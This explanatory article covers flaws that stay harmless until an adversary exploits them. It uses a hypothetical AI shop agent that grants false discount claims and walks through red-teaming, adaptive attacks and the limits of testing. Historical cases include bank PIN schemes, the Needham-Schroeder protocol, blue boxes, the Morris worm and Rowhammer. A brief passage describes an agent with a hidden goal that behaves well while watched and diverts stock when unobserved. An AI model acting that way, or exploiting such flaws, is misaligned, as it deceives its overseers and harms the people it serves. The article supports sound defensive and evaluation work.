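# Flaws that do no harm until a capable adversary exploits them

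## What is a flaw that does no harm until someone exploits it?

A *latent exploitable flaw* is a flaw that rarely or never causes harm in ordinary use but that an adversary can trigger on purpose. Such flaws occur in software, game-playing programs, market rules and AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle its orders, and the agent grants any discount a customer claims. If a customer writes that the shop promised ten percent off because the last parcel came late, the agent takes off ten percent without checking. The shop's customers are honest, so their claims are true and the shop loses nothing for a year. Then a new customer falsely claims that the shop promised ninety percent off, and the agent grants it.

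The agent has not changed since the day before. For a year it had worked in a *cooperative setting*, one where nobody the system meets is trying to make it fail. The new customer is an *adversary*, or exploiter, which is a person, program or AI that gains from a system's failure and chooses its actions to cause that failure. An adversary need not be malicious. A shopping bot that tries a thousand phrasings and keeps whichever gets the lowest price is an adversary to this shop, even if its owner only wanted a good deal on shoes.

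The accounts recorded the agent's *average-case performance*, which is how well a system does on typical inputs. Its *worst-case performance*, which is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst, was terrible from the first day. The two can differ by any amount, and in a cooperative setting nobody has a reason to look for the difference.

To find out how vulnerable the agent is, the owners can hire people to try to cheat it. This is *red-teaming*, attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its flaws. They can also train the agent on the cheating messages so that it learns to resist them, which is *adversarial training*. Either way, they will want an *attack success rate*, and they should check how it is defined, because people use the term both for the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal and for the share of attacked cases in which at least one attempt does. If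 the testers send fifty messages to each of ten copies of the agent, and one message in each fifty works, then 2% of the attempts succeeded and 100% of the copies gave away stock. If the owners then block every message containing the word "promised", they will learn little about the block by repeating the old messages. They need an *adaptive attack*, one that somebody designs or adjusts after studying the defence it faces, for example by writing "guaranteed" instead.

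All of this work depends on a *threat model*, a statement of what the designers assume an adversary wants, knows and can do. The shop had an unwritten one, which was that customers want goods at the right price and tell the truth.

### Four conditions for harm

For a latent flaw to do harm, it must exist, and an adversary must be able to reach it, find it, and gain something by using it. Only the flaw's existence depends on the system alone. The other three conditions depend partly on the world around the system, which can change while the system stays the same.

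A bank fraud from the era of offline cash machines had all four. Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer* describes how one of Britain's largest banks wanted its machines to pay out small sums while the mainframe was busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip so that the machines could check it offline. But nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it. A man with access to a card-encoding machine found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, keep his own PIN, and empty the other person's account. Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, add that many banks used the scheme, that the flaw was discovered years after the scheme's introduction, and that the thief wrote a manual for others once he was in prison. Customers could not lose money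 to the flaw until someone deliberately rewrote the strip on a card.

It isn't always obvious whether a system has a flaw. In the standard vocabulary of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, a fault is dormant until something makes it produce an error, and a vulnerability is an internal fault that enables an external one to do harm. The paper notes that a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users, because the specification may leave out part of the environment the system will work in. The shop's agent, for example, was told to "Honour the discounts we have promised", which works well if customers are truthful. The paper also allows for vulnerabilities that designers knowingly leave in to save money or make a system easier to use. The shop may have skipped the lookup because it slowed down the checkout,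 and for a year that would have been a sensible trade.

New users or connections change who can reach a flaw. If only the shop's staff had typed in discount claims, customers could not have reached the flaw, but a chat window on the website exposes it to everyone. Anderson and Bond describe a real case from banking. Banks keep their cryptographic keys in special processors with restricted access, but some application program must be able to call the processor, and a corrupt insider or malware will sometimes control that program. One such processor computed a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret key, and released the PIN only in encrypted form. A separate command encrypted communications keys for cash machines. The processor treated the two kinds of secret key as the same type, so an attacker could submit an account number as a communications key and have it encrypted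 under the PIN key, which revealed the PIN. Each command was harmless alone, and the combination was dangerous only when someone dishonest could call the processor.

The ability to find flaws is the condition that has changed most visibly of late. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that the AI company, working with an internal research model, found an eighteen-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the code that starts a machine before its operating system loads). The fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and until it does, they will keep running the flawed code even though the flaw is now public. Skill is becoming less of a barrier too. Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models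 to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use.

People most easily forget that an attacker must have something to gain, a condition that explains much of everyday safety. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) examines why most internet users take few precautions, yet most come through each year unharmed. It argues that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that work in a particular case are not. A dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but learning a million people's dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that the textbook adversary tries every attack on one victim until something works. With two billion people online, there cannot be one such adversary for each of them; even two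 million attackers would face a thousand users apiece. Attackers also bear the cost of finding victims worth attacking. If one person in a hundred is profitable to attack, and certain signs identify a profitable victim 90% of the time, the same signs will be right less than 1% of the time when only one person in a hundred thousand is profitable.

For attackers who want money, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the accounts into one line:

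value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

In the shop example, with made-up figures, a false claim saves $30 an order, a cheat can place ten orders before anyone notices, and working out the trick takes $1,000 worth of someone's time. The attack would lose $700, so the shop is safe. If an AI model cuts the cost of finding the trick to $20, the attack earns $280. If the cost stays at $1,000 but fifty shops install the same agent, the attack earns $14,000. Neither change alters the first shop's agent. Carlini and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why attackers have mostly left obscure software alone. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. That protection lasts only while finding flaws is expensive, and Otto's six hours suggest that it is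 weakening.

Some attackers want something other than money. Carlini and colleagues recall that curiosity drove the Morris worm, an early attack on the internet, and that ideology drove the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website. States attack to gather intelligence or to disable an opponent's infrastructure. So a flaw that no thief would bother with can become worth exploiting when an attacker with a different motive appears, even if the costs stay the same.

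A year without losses therefore doesn't show whether the shop's agent has a flaw. The shop would have had the same year if the agent had no flaw, or if it had one that nobody had found, could reach, or cared to use. The shop can count on another year without losses only if the agent has no flaw.

### Protection from chance and protection from malice

Engineers have long known how to build things that survive bad luck, but Anderson and Needham explain why that skill does not carry over to opponents. They discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and agree on secret keys. Although a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham attribute these errors to the fact that the messages cross a network that an opponent may control.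 They compare designing for such a network to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this programming Satan's computer, and contrast it with the more common problem of programming Murphy's, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will.

The security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts Murphy's computer with Satan's in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001). Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, while Satan's contains an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. An adversary will repeat an attack because it worked, whereas a random fault is no more likely to recur because it did damage before. Schneier's earlier *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999) uses the same images to distinguish safety engineering, which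 deals with random faults, from security engineering, which deals with faults that someone causes deliberately.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give a small example in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule, and Bob recomputes it. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message, compute the right checksum for her version and send both, and Bob's check will pass. A typical 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random errors, but it misses every forgery by someone who knows the rule. A longer checksum would catch more random errors but wouldn't stop Eve, because she could compute that too. To protect against her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which does a similar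 job but depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

Needham had learned this from his own work. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two parties prove who they are by decrypting each other's random numbers. Alice sends Bob a number that only he can decrypt. Bob sends it back with a number of his own, in a form that only Alice can decrypt, and she returns Bob's number to show that she could read it. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe noticed that if Alice opens a conversation with a dishonest participant, Charlie, he can impersonate her to Bob. Charlie passes her first message on to Bob as if he were Alice. He cannot read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's own reply, decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Charlie. Charlie gives it to Bob, who is now convinced that he is talking to Alice. The repair is to write the parties'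 names into the messages.

Line noise would not produce that sequence. A participant has to cause it deliberately, and early protocol designers had not planned for dishonest participants. Anderson and Bond, discussing a different weakness in Needham and Schroeder's work, note that the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. Later threat models included dishonest insiders, which made a protocol that had met its original aim vulnerable.

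Not every system needs to be designed against an adversary who will try everything. By Herley's arithmetic, most people never meet such an adversary, and defending against everything has no natural end. Anderson and Needham say that one of their stricter protocol repairs might be overkill in some applications. But the case for a weaker defense depends on whether attackers can reach the flaw, whether they discover it, and what they gain from exploiting it all staying the same, and the designer usually doesn't fully control any of these.

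### Two neighbouring problems

Systems also fail when conditions change, without anyone trying to make them fail. Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and the agent misreads foreign dates and accepts expired vouchers. The shop loses money, but Lin and colleagues class such shifts as a safety problem rather than a security one. The errors are only as frequent as the confusing dates, and some of them favour the shop. Fixing the most common misreadings removes most of the loss. The same repair may do very little against a cheat, who will switch to whatever errors remain.

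Lin and colleagues distinguish cases by intent. For latent exploitable flaws, it seems better to ask whether anything selects the failure, since the shopping bot from earlier does so very efficiently without any ill will. The weakness may be identical in both kinds of case. Avižienis and colleagues note that an intrusion closely resembles a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding.

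Backdoors and hidden goals belong in a separate category. Avižienis and colleagues use the term malicious logic for things like logic bombs and trapdoors, which someone plants during development in order to do harm later. They contrast it with the typical software vulnerability, an honest mistake such as a missing check on the length of an input. In the shop, a backdoor might be a contractor's secret rule that one particular account never pays. An agent with a hidden goal would behave well while the owners watched and divert stock when they stopped. In both cases, harmful behavior is held back until the right moment. The agent that believes every discount claim holds nothing back, and would have given a ninety percent discount to the first customer who asked. An inspector who searched its code and reasoning for signs of a plot would find none. The categories can still overlap, since an outsider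 who stumbles on the contractor's secret rule can use it like any other flaw.

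## Why do ordinary tests miss flaws that an attacker can find?

Suppose the shop's owners had tested their discount agent before opening it to customers, by replaying a thousand old customer messages and comparing what the agent granted with what the shop owed. The agent would have passed, and it would have passed again on ten thousand more messages from honest customers.

A little notation shows why. Let L(x) be the loss that an input x causes, and D(x) the probability that an ordinary user's input is x. Tests on ordinary inputs estimate the expected loss:

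expected loss = sum of D(x) × L(x) over all inputs x

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If A is the set of inputs that the attacker can send, the shop has to worry about the maximum loss:

maximum loss = largest L(x) among the inputs x in A

A small expected loss limits the loss from any one input, but the limit is weaker for rarer inputs. If no input produces a gain that offsets losses elsewhere, the loss L(x) on an input cannot exceed the expected loss divided by the input's probability D(x), because otherwise that input alone would push the average higher. If the shop loses one cent per message on average, a message that makes up a tenth of the traffic can cost at most ten cents, but one that turns up once in 100 million can cost up to a million dollars. Honest customers never falsely claim ninety percent off, so D(x) is zero for that message and the shop's excellent average put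 no limit on what it could cost. Game theorists measure a similar worst case as exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to the opponent that is best against it, compared with optimal play.

### One input in 100 million

Suppose a flaw costs $500 each time it occurs, and one ordinary input in 100 million triggers it. The chance that it appears at least once in a million ordinary uses is

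1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1%

The expected loss over all million uses is $5, and no sensible owner would spend a week looking for it.

An attacker's program that tries a billion random inputs of the same kind should hit the flaw about ten times, and the chance that it misses every time is roughly 1 in 22,000. At a thousand tries a second, the search takes less than twelve days. If the attacker has a copy of the software, the owner won't see the search. Once the program finds an input that works, the attacker can send it again, and a thousand repeats cost the owner $500,000.

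A popular service will also eventually receive a billion ordinary inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. In the $500 example, a billion ordinary uses would cause about ten accidents, costing $5,000 in total. The users who triggered them would have no reason to do it again.

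An input that caused a failure once will cause it every time only if the failure depends on the input alone. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, failure depends partly on the starting conditions and partly on chance. An ordinary test estimates the average failure probability across all starting conditions, but an adversary who wants a failure as soon as possible should find the condition with the highest failure probability and keep using it.

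Random search would be hopeless against a much rarer flaw. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave, and it receives a billion inputs a second. If the inputs it receives are unrelated to the flaw, the system will not misbehave before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the system may still be able to construct a bad input directly, as Eve did with her checksum. A character in the dialogue adds that the opponent matters less than the optimization, meaning that something is systematically selecting for unusual outcomes.

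Uesato and colleagues measured how much faster a directed search finds failures than random testing does. They trained simulated humanoid robots to stand up without falling, then looked for starting postures from which the robots fell. With random postures, the median robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would have needed more than 300,000 attempts, more than the robot's whole training had used. The team then used records from earlier, clumsier versions of the same robot to train a program to predict falls. When they ran only the postures this program rated most dangerous, they needed a median of 33 attempts to find a fall. In a driving simulator, the same method cut the median search from 1,000 attempts to 5.

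The team took all of these postures and race tracks from the same range as the ordinary tests, so ordinary testing could have found the failures but was unlikely to. The method depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. An attacker would have a harder time if the target had no weaker versions to learn from.

### What a clean record proves

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from the newly popular keyhole operations. They recommended a formula from the statistician Hanley, now known as the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.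 After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can therefore rule out complication rates above about 3%, but not rates much lower than that.

If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n cases pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, that is p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

After a million clean uses, the bound is three in a million, which is 300 times the true rate of the flaw in the $500 example. Lowering the bound to one in 100 million would take 300 million clean uses. Uesato and colleagues describe a car company that would rather not sell a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles. Its test drivers would have to cover at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car meets that limit, and by the rule of three they would need 300 million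 miles without an accident.

Common failures take far fewer tests to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's research lab, works out the numbers for tests that send harmful requests to AI models. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of such requests, 299 requests are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful response below 5%, and one widely used test set has 520. But if a harm is rarer than about one request in 70,000, even 100,000 harmless responses would reduce the odds of that rate, relative to a rate half as high, by less than half.

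These bounds apply only to inputs like the tested ones, because the p in the formula is the failure rate under the distribution that the tester sampled from. The rate under another distribution can be different. If the shop's agent handled 30,000 honest claims without a loss, the owners could be 95% confident that it mishandles at most one honest claim in 10,000, but it would still grant every false claim. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers choose and score their requests and on what they assume about the attacker.

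More refined statistics have the same restriction. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives developers a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure they haven't seen before, so they can stop testing when the bound is low enough. The bound holds if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, or if the developers know how the two differ, but nobody knows in advance which distribution an attacker will choose. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the attacker can look at what has happened so far and then set the failure probability of each new task anywhere from the rate in clean conditions, which is all that clean tests measure, up to some higher ceiling.

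*Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, compares software testing to predators hunting rabbits. Where snakes hunt them, alert rabbits survive whether they run fast or slowly, and slow running does no harm until foxes arrive. Testing similarly removes the defects that the tests happen to trigger and leaves the others. According to the chapter, test results are therefore almost no guide to how a program will do in another environment.

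### The attacker moves after the defender

A fixed test set contains attacks chosen in advance, so developers can adjust the system until it passes. A real attacker studies the design after the defender has committed to it, and then chooses an attack.

The order can decide the outcome. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors. If the burglar has to commit to a door first, the guard stands there and the burglary always fails. If the guard has to commit first and the burglar can see where he is standing, the burglary always succeeds. More generally, for a defence d, an attack a and a resulting loss L(d, a):

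min over d of [max over a of L(d, a)] ≥ max over a of [min over d of L(d, a)]

A defender never does better by choosing before the attacker than by choosing after, and often does worse. A system that passes a fixed test has done well in the easier order, where the attacker chooses first.

Lock testing shows the same problem over a longer period. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how a laboratory in 2000 might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but set no requirement for bumping, which means striking a specially cut key so that the pins jump. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat, though the certified locks had not changed. German laboratories have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks improve, while American ones seem reluctant, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

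An attacker who moves second can also exploit the defender's own measurements. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people base decisions on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Three need no opponent: selecting for a high score also selects for noise, extreme scores can lie outside the range where the measure worked, and the person in charge can intervene in a way that breaks the link between the measure and what it stands for. In the fourth, the *adversarial* form, someone with different goals causes the breakdown.

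Their simplest model of it has a regulator whose measure equals the true goal plus something irrelevant, X. The agent sees this measure and then chooses one of its own:

regulator's measure = regulator's goal + X

agent's measure = agent's goal × X

Suppose the shop now approves only claims that look like past true ones, with an order number and a plausible reason. The regulator's goal is honesty, and X is presentation, scored +1 if good and −1 if poor. The cheat's goal is a large discount, so a large one scores +1 and a small one −1. A cheat who multiplies these two scores and sends only claims where the product is +1 will send well-presented claims for large discounts and badly presented claims for small ones. If the shop approved everything, the cheat would gain nothing from this choice, because half the discounts would be small. But the shop rejects the badly presented claims, so the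 cheat receives only large discounts.

No real cheat would bother to send the small claims. But the model shows that the cheat's choice is worthless until the shop applies its filter, so nobody could have seen the danger by studying the claims that came in before the filter existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar warning about its own results. It measures what happens when an AI model is trained to score highly with a second model that stands in for a better judge. The paper says that adversarial Goodhart was not expected, because the models studied were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose. It cautions that the patterns it found might break down once models can do so.

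### Every hole against one hole

An attacker needs only one open flaw, so a defender has to find and close every serious one. Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with two imaginary people. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer for the Irish Republican Army, and Brian has to stop him by finding the flaws first. The computer runs a program with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and manages 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours.

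If each of a million bugs appears once in a billion hours, one appears every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy therefore finds about one bug in his first year, as Anderson says. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 1%. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%, both ten times too high. He also has Brian finding Paddy's bug after ten years, but on these assumptions the chance by then is only about 10%. Brian would need roughly 460 years for a 99% chance.

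The slips made Brian look better than he was, so correcting them strengthens the argument. The 2008 edition of Anderson's textbook gives the right results in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*. The 2020 edition also changes the inputs, giving the attacker 10,000 hours and the defender 100,000,000. The attacker then finds ten bugs and the defender 100,000. The defender has a 10% chance of having found any particular one of the attacker's ten, and about a one in ten billion chance of having found them all.

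In general, the defender's chance of having found every flaw that the attacker has is c^m, where c is the share of all flaws that the defender has found and m is the number that the attacker has. Even a defender who has found 99% of the flaws has only a 37% chance of having found all 100 of an attacker's flaws. Someone also has to repair the flaws, and Anderson expects Brian to send so many reports that Microsoft stops dealing with them.

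The example relies on the strong assumptions that both men search at random, that all the bugs are equally hard to find, and that finding one reveals nothing about the next. Anderson considers several ways the defender's odds might improve. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers to find one a year, but Brian is no more likely to have found it first. A more hopeful possibility is that many bugs have a common cause. If half of the dangerous ones come from programs writing past the end of a block of memory, a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove them all at once. Designers can also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly.

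*Assurance and Sustainability* acknowledges that real flaws are correlated, which may help Brian considerably. If he and Paddy tend to look in the same places, his chance of having found Paddy's bug is higher than 1%. Researchers also use the overlap between testers' discoveries to estimate how many flaws remain. The chapter adds that repairing a whole class of flaws has taken years, and that new classes keep appearing. Anderson's figures seem best read as an illustration of how poor a well-funded defender's odds can be, rather than as an estimate for any real program.

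### Who takes part in the tests

Most tests involve people who want the system to work or don't care whether it does. Customers in a trial want their orders, and the developers' colleagues want the launch to go ahead. Schneier gives the example of an encrypted phone. Its owner can make and receive calls, and can even try to eavesdrop and fail, without learning whether the phone is secure. A serious eavesdropper will have more skill than the owner and a reason to keep trying.

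Paid inspectors don't necessarily have a motive to find flaws. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson's 2001 article argues that this encourages vendors to look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions, and reports that the scheme had served badly in every disputed case he had worked on. *Assurance and Sustainability* calls friendly reviews "essentially useless" compared with the work of people seriously trying to break a system. It prefers arrangements that give reviewers a reason to find flaws. NASA paid contractors a bonus for each bug they found in software for crewed spaceflight, and IBM had two cryptography teams, in New York and North Carolina, that tried to break each other's designs.

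People who gain from a flaw have good reason to hide it from the defender. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a new way into Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but staying silent would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its own successful operations, but would probably not learn of foreign operations against Americans.

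Sometimes nobody has a motive to exploit a flaw until the system is running. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India. People began breeding cobras to kill for the money, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Even a careful survey of snake-catchers before the announcement would have found no breeders, because breeding cobras was not profitable until the reward existed.

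### Systems without the flaw

None of this shows that any particular system has a latent exploitable flaw. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. As the security professional in the MIRI dialogue says, an attacker's cleverness makes no difference if the system has no way to misbehave.

For some systems, testers can establish the maximum loss. A component that takes two bytes of input has 65,536 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all in moments and, if the output depends on nothing else, learn the maximum loss exactly. Mathematical proof can cover input sets far too large to try, but *System Evaluation and Assurance* warns that people have broken many cryptographic designs that had proofs of security, usually because one of the proof's assumptions was unrealistic or had become so.

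Ordinary testing can uncover some security flaws, although Schneier writes that no amount of functional testing ever can. If one ordinary input in a thousand triggers a flaw, a few thousand uses will probably expose it, even if nobody is thinking about security. The flaws that remain after long use are the ones that ordinary users rarely or never trigger. The number of such flaws in a large program cannot be derived from probability theory. Anderson assumed a million bugs for his example, and replacing that assumption with evidence requires looking for bugs in real software.

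## How long have software flaws gone unexploited, and what ended that?

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, quotes estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review, so a carefully reviewed program of a million lines would still have between 30 and 2,000. Only some bugs weaken security, and attackers can exploit only some of those. But exploitable bugs have often remained in working systems for years, sometimes in plain view.

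### Telephone tones

By the 1940s AT&T had found a way to automate long-distance calls in North America by sending control signals as sounds. An idle line between two exchanges carried a steady tone of 2,600 hertz. To place a call, an exchange found a line carrying the tone and stopped sending it from its own end. The distant exchange detected this and stopped sending its tone too. The first exchange then sent each digit of the number as a pair of tones. When somebody hung up, the steady tone returned and the line was free again.

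All these signals travelled on the same line as the callers' voices. The engineers knew that background music might contain the right frequency and set off the receiving equipment by accident, so the equipment reacted only if the tone was strong compared with the rest of the sound. That was a reasonable defence against background music, but it did nothing against a caller who deliberately played a clean tone.

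A few callers set it off by accident when they whistled while waiting for an answer and found that the call had gone dead. Joe Engressia, who later became a well-known explorer of the phone network, discovered the effect at age seven. Callers could profit from it by dialing a free number and playing the tone before anyone answered. The distant exchange behaved as if the caller had hung up, but the line to it stayed open, so the caller could send the tone pairs for any number in the country while the billing equipment recorded a free call.

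That required the right frequencies, which AT&T's engineers published in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in November 1960. According to *Washington State Magazine*, Ralph Barclay, an eighteen-year-old engineering student, found the new issue in his university library that year and worked out how to get into the phone system. In Slate's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), a reprint of Ron Rosenbaum's 1971 *Esquire* article, a man called Gilbertson says the phone company's "one big mistake" was letting a journal print the tones. He had a working device, called a *blue box*, about twelve hours after reading them.

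Gilbertson may have been too hard on the journal. According to History of Information, a reference site, other papers had also included the tones, and a 1950 Bell advertisement had printed the digits as musical notes. Anyone with a tape recorder and a long-distance line could have collected the tones. Secrecy might have delayed exploitation, but the weakness was that the network accepted the right tones from anyone.

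Transistors also helped by making blue boxes portable, since one built with 1940s vacuum tubes would have been bulky and power-hungry. AT&T's security staff caught their first blue box in about 1962, and Rosenbaum's article attracted many more users. AT&T permanently fixed the flaw by moving the signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach, which had made most blue boxes useless by the 1980s. The design had been in use for more than a decade before the first blue boxes appeared, and AT&T then took about two more decades to replace it.

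### The Morris worm

The internet of the 1980s mostly connected universities, laboratories and research companies, and the programmers who wrote much of its software assumed that its users were colleagues. Many machines let users of certain other machines log in without a password. A common mail program, sendmail, had a debugging feature that let developers run commands on a distant machine by sending it mail, and many administrators left the feature on when they installed the program.

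A program called finger gave information about a machine's users, such as when somebody had last logged in. It set aside 512 bytes for each request and never checked whether the request fitted. Legitimate requests contained a user's name or nothing, so they always fitted. A longer request spilled over into neighbouring memory, and a sender who chose the extra bytes carefully could make the machine run the sender's own instructions.

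On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between machines by using all of these openings and by guessing passwords. The worm deleted no files, but machines filled up with copies and slowed to a standstill. Morris had worried that administrators might keep it out by faking the signs of an existing infection, so he made it install itself one time in seven even where it seemed to be running already. The usual rough estimate is that it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 or so machines then on the internet.

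Morris was an insider with a legitimate account on the network, much like Charlie in Needham and Schroeder's protocol. His program succeeded because so many machines shared the same few flaws.

### Rowhammer

The third case, Rowhammer, began as a hardware fault. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and because the charge leaks away, the memory has to refresh every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row slightly disturbs its neighbours. As manufacturers packed cells more tightly, the disturbance grew until a program could flip a bit in a neighbouring row by reading the same rows often enough between two refreshes.

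Computer security depends heavily on memory not behaving this way. An operating system keeps programs apart by controlling which parts of memory each can write to, and this only works if writing to one part leaves the others unchanged.

Ordinary programs seldom cause the fault. When a program repeatedly reads the same data, the processor normally supplies it from a small, fast store called a cache instead of main memory. To hammer a row, a program has to keep bypassing the cache, and programmers have little reason to make it do so unless they want to flip bits.

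Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first detailed study of the fault in 2014 and summarized it in *RowHammer* (2016). They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found the fault in 110. The earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had the fault. Mutlu, one of the researchers, recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that people in the industry knew of the problem in 2012. A conference rejected the paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next conference also voted against it.

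The paper suggested that attackers could exploit the fault, but few readers seem to have worried. According to the summary of a later Black Hat talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), most people still considered it a reliability problem, apparently because the bit flips were random and looked impractical to exploit.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed otherwise on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. They found that a cell that has flipped once will probably flip again under the same treatment. An attacker can therefore search for a cell whose flip would be useful, get the operating system to store something important there, and then hammer the rows beside it. One of their demonstration programs started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained control of the computer's entire memory. They saw flips in 15 of the 29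 laptops they tested, though many were the same model, and they warn that the sample was not representative.

Seaborn and Dullien note that memory errors had been exploited before. In a 2003 paper, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel used random memory errors to break out of a Java virtual machine, which is supposed to confine the programs that run in it. Seaborn and Dullien suspect that memory manufacturers had thought of Rowhammer only as a reliability problem, and think that more public discussion would have exposed the danger sooner.

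On one laptop, hammering the memory flipped a bit in less than five minutes. After one of the first repairs, a firmware update that probably made the memory refresh more often, it took almost forty minutes. That eightfold improvement would be a good defence against accidental flips, but an attacker only has to run the program for longer.

Manufacturers later built protection into the memory and described their new chips as free of Rowhammer. Mutlu and colleagues bypassed that protection in 2020 with a different hammering pattern, and later bypassed the defences of every chip they tested. The underlying fault had also worsened as memory cells shrank. In the most advanced chips, without protection, about 10,000 activations of a row could trigger it, orders of magnitude fewer than a decade before.

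Mutlu's history describes attacks that researchers built and mentions no thefts or sabotage. We can therefore learn a good deal from Rowhammer about how long experts can misjudge a flaw, but little about how often criminals find such a flaw worth using.

### How long secret flaws stay secret

Stories like these don't show how long a typical flaw survives. People who know of a *zero-day vulnerability*, one for which no fix is public, usually have good reasons to keep quiet. But a group of vulnerability researchers, whom Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY, gave them information on a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. Over half were still unknown to the public.

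The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after BUSBY found the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The flaws had existed for longer, because the count started when BUSBY discovered them, not when a programmer made the mistake. Once the group had a flaw, the median exploit took 22 days to write, and almost a third took a week or less.

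Ablon and Bogart also looked at how often other people find the same flaw and make it public. This happened to about 5.7% of the collection in a typical year, under 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over all fourteen years. Ablon and Bogart point out that people on either side of an argument about secrecy could pick whichever of these numbers suits them.

The 5.7% is probably too low as a forecast for a newly found flaw. If the risk of exposure were the same every day, an average life of 6.9 years would imply that

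1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13%

of flaws become public in their first year. The study's own survival estimates, with a quarter of exploits gone in eighteen months, also point to something above 5.7%. That figure is a median over one-year windows, and the windows differed a great deal from one another.

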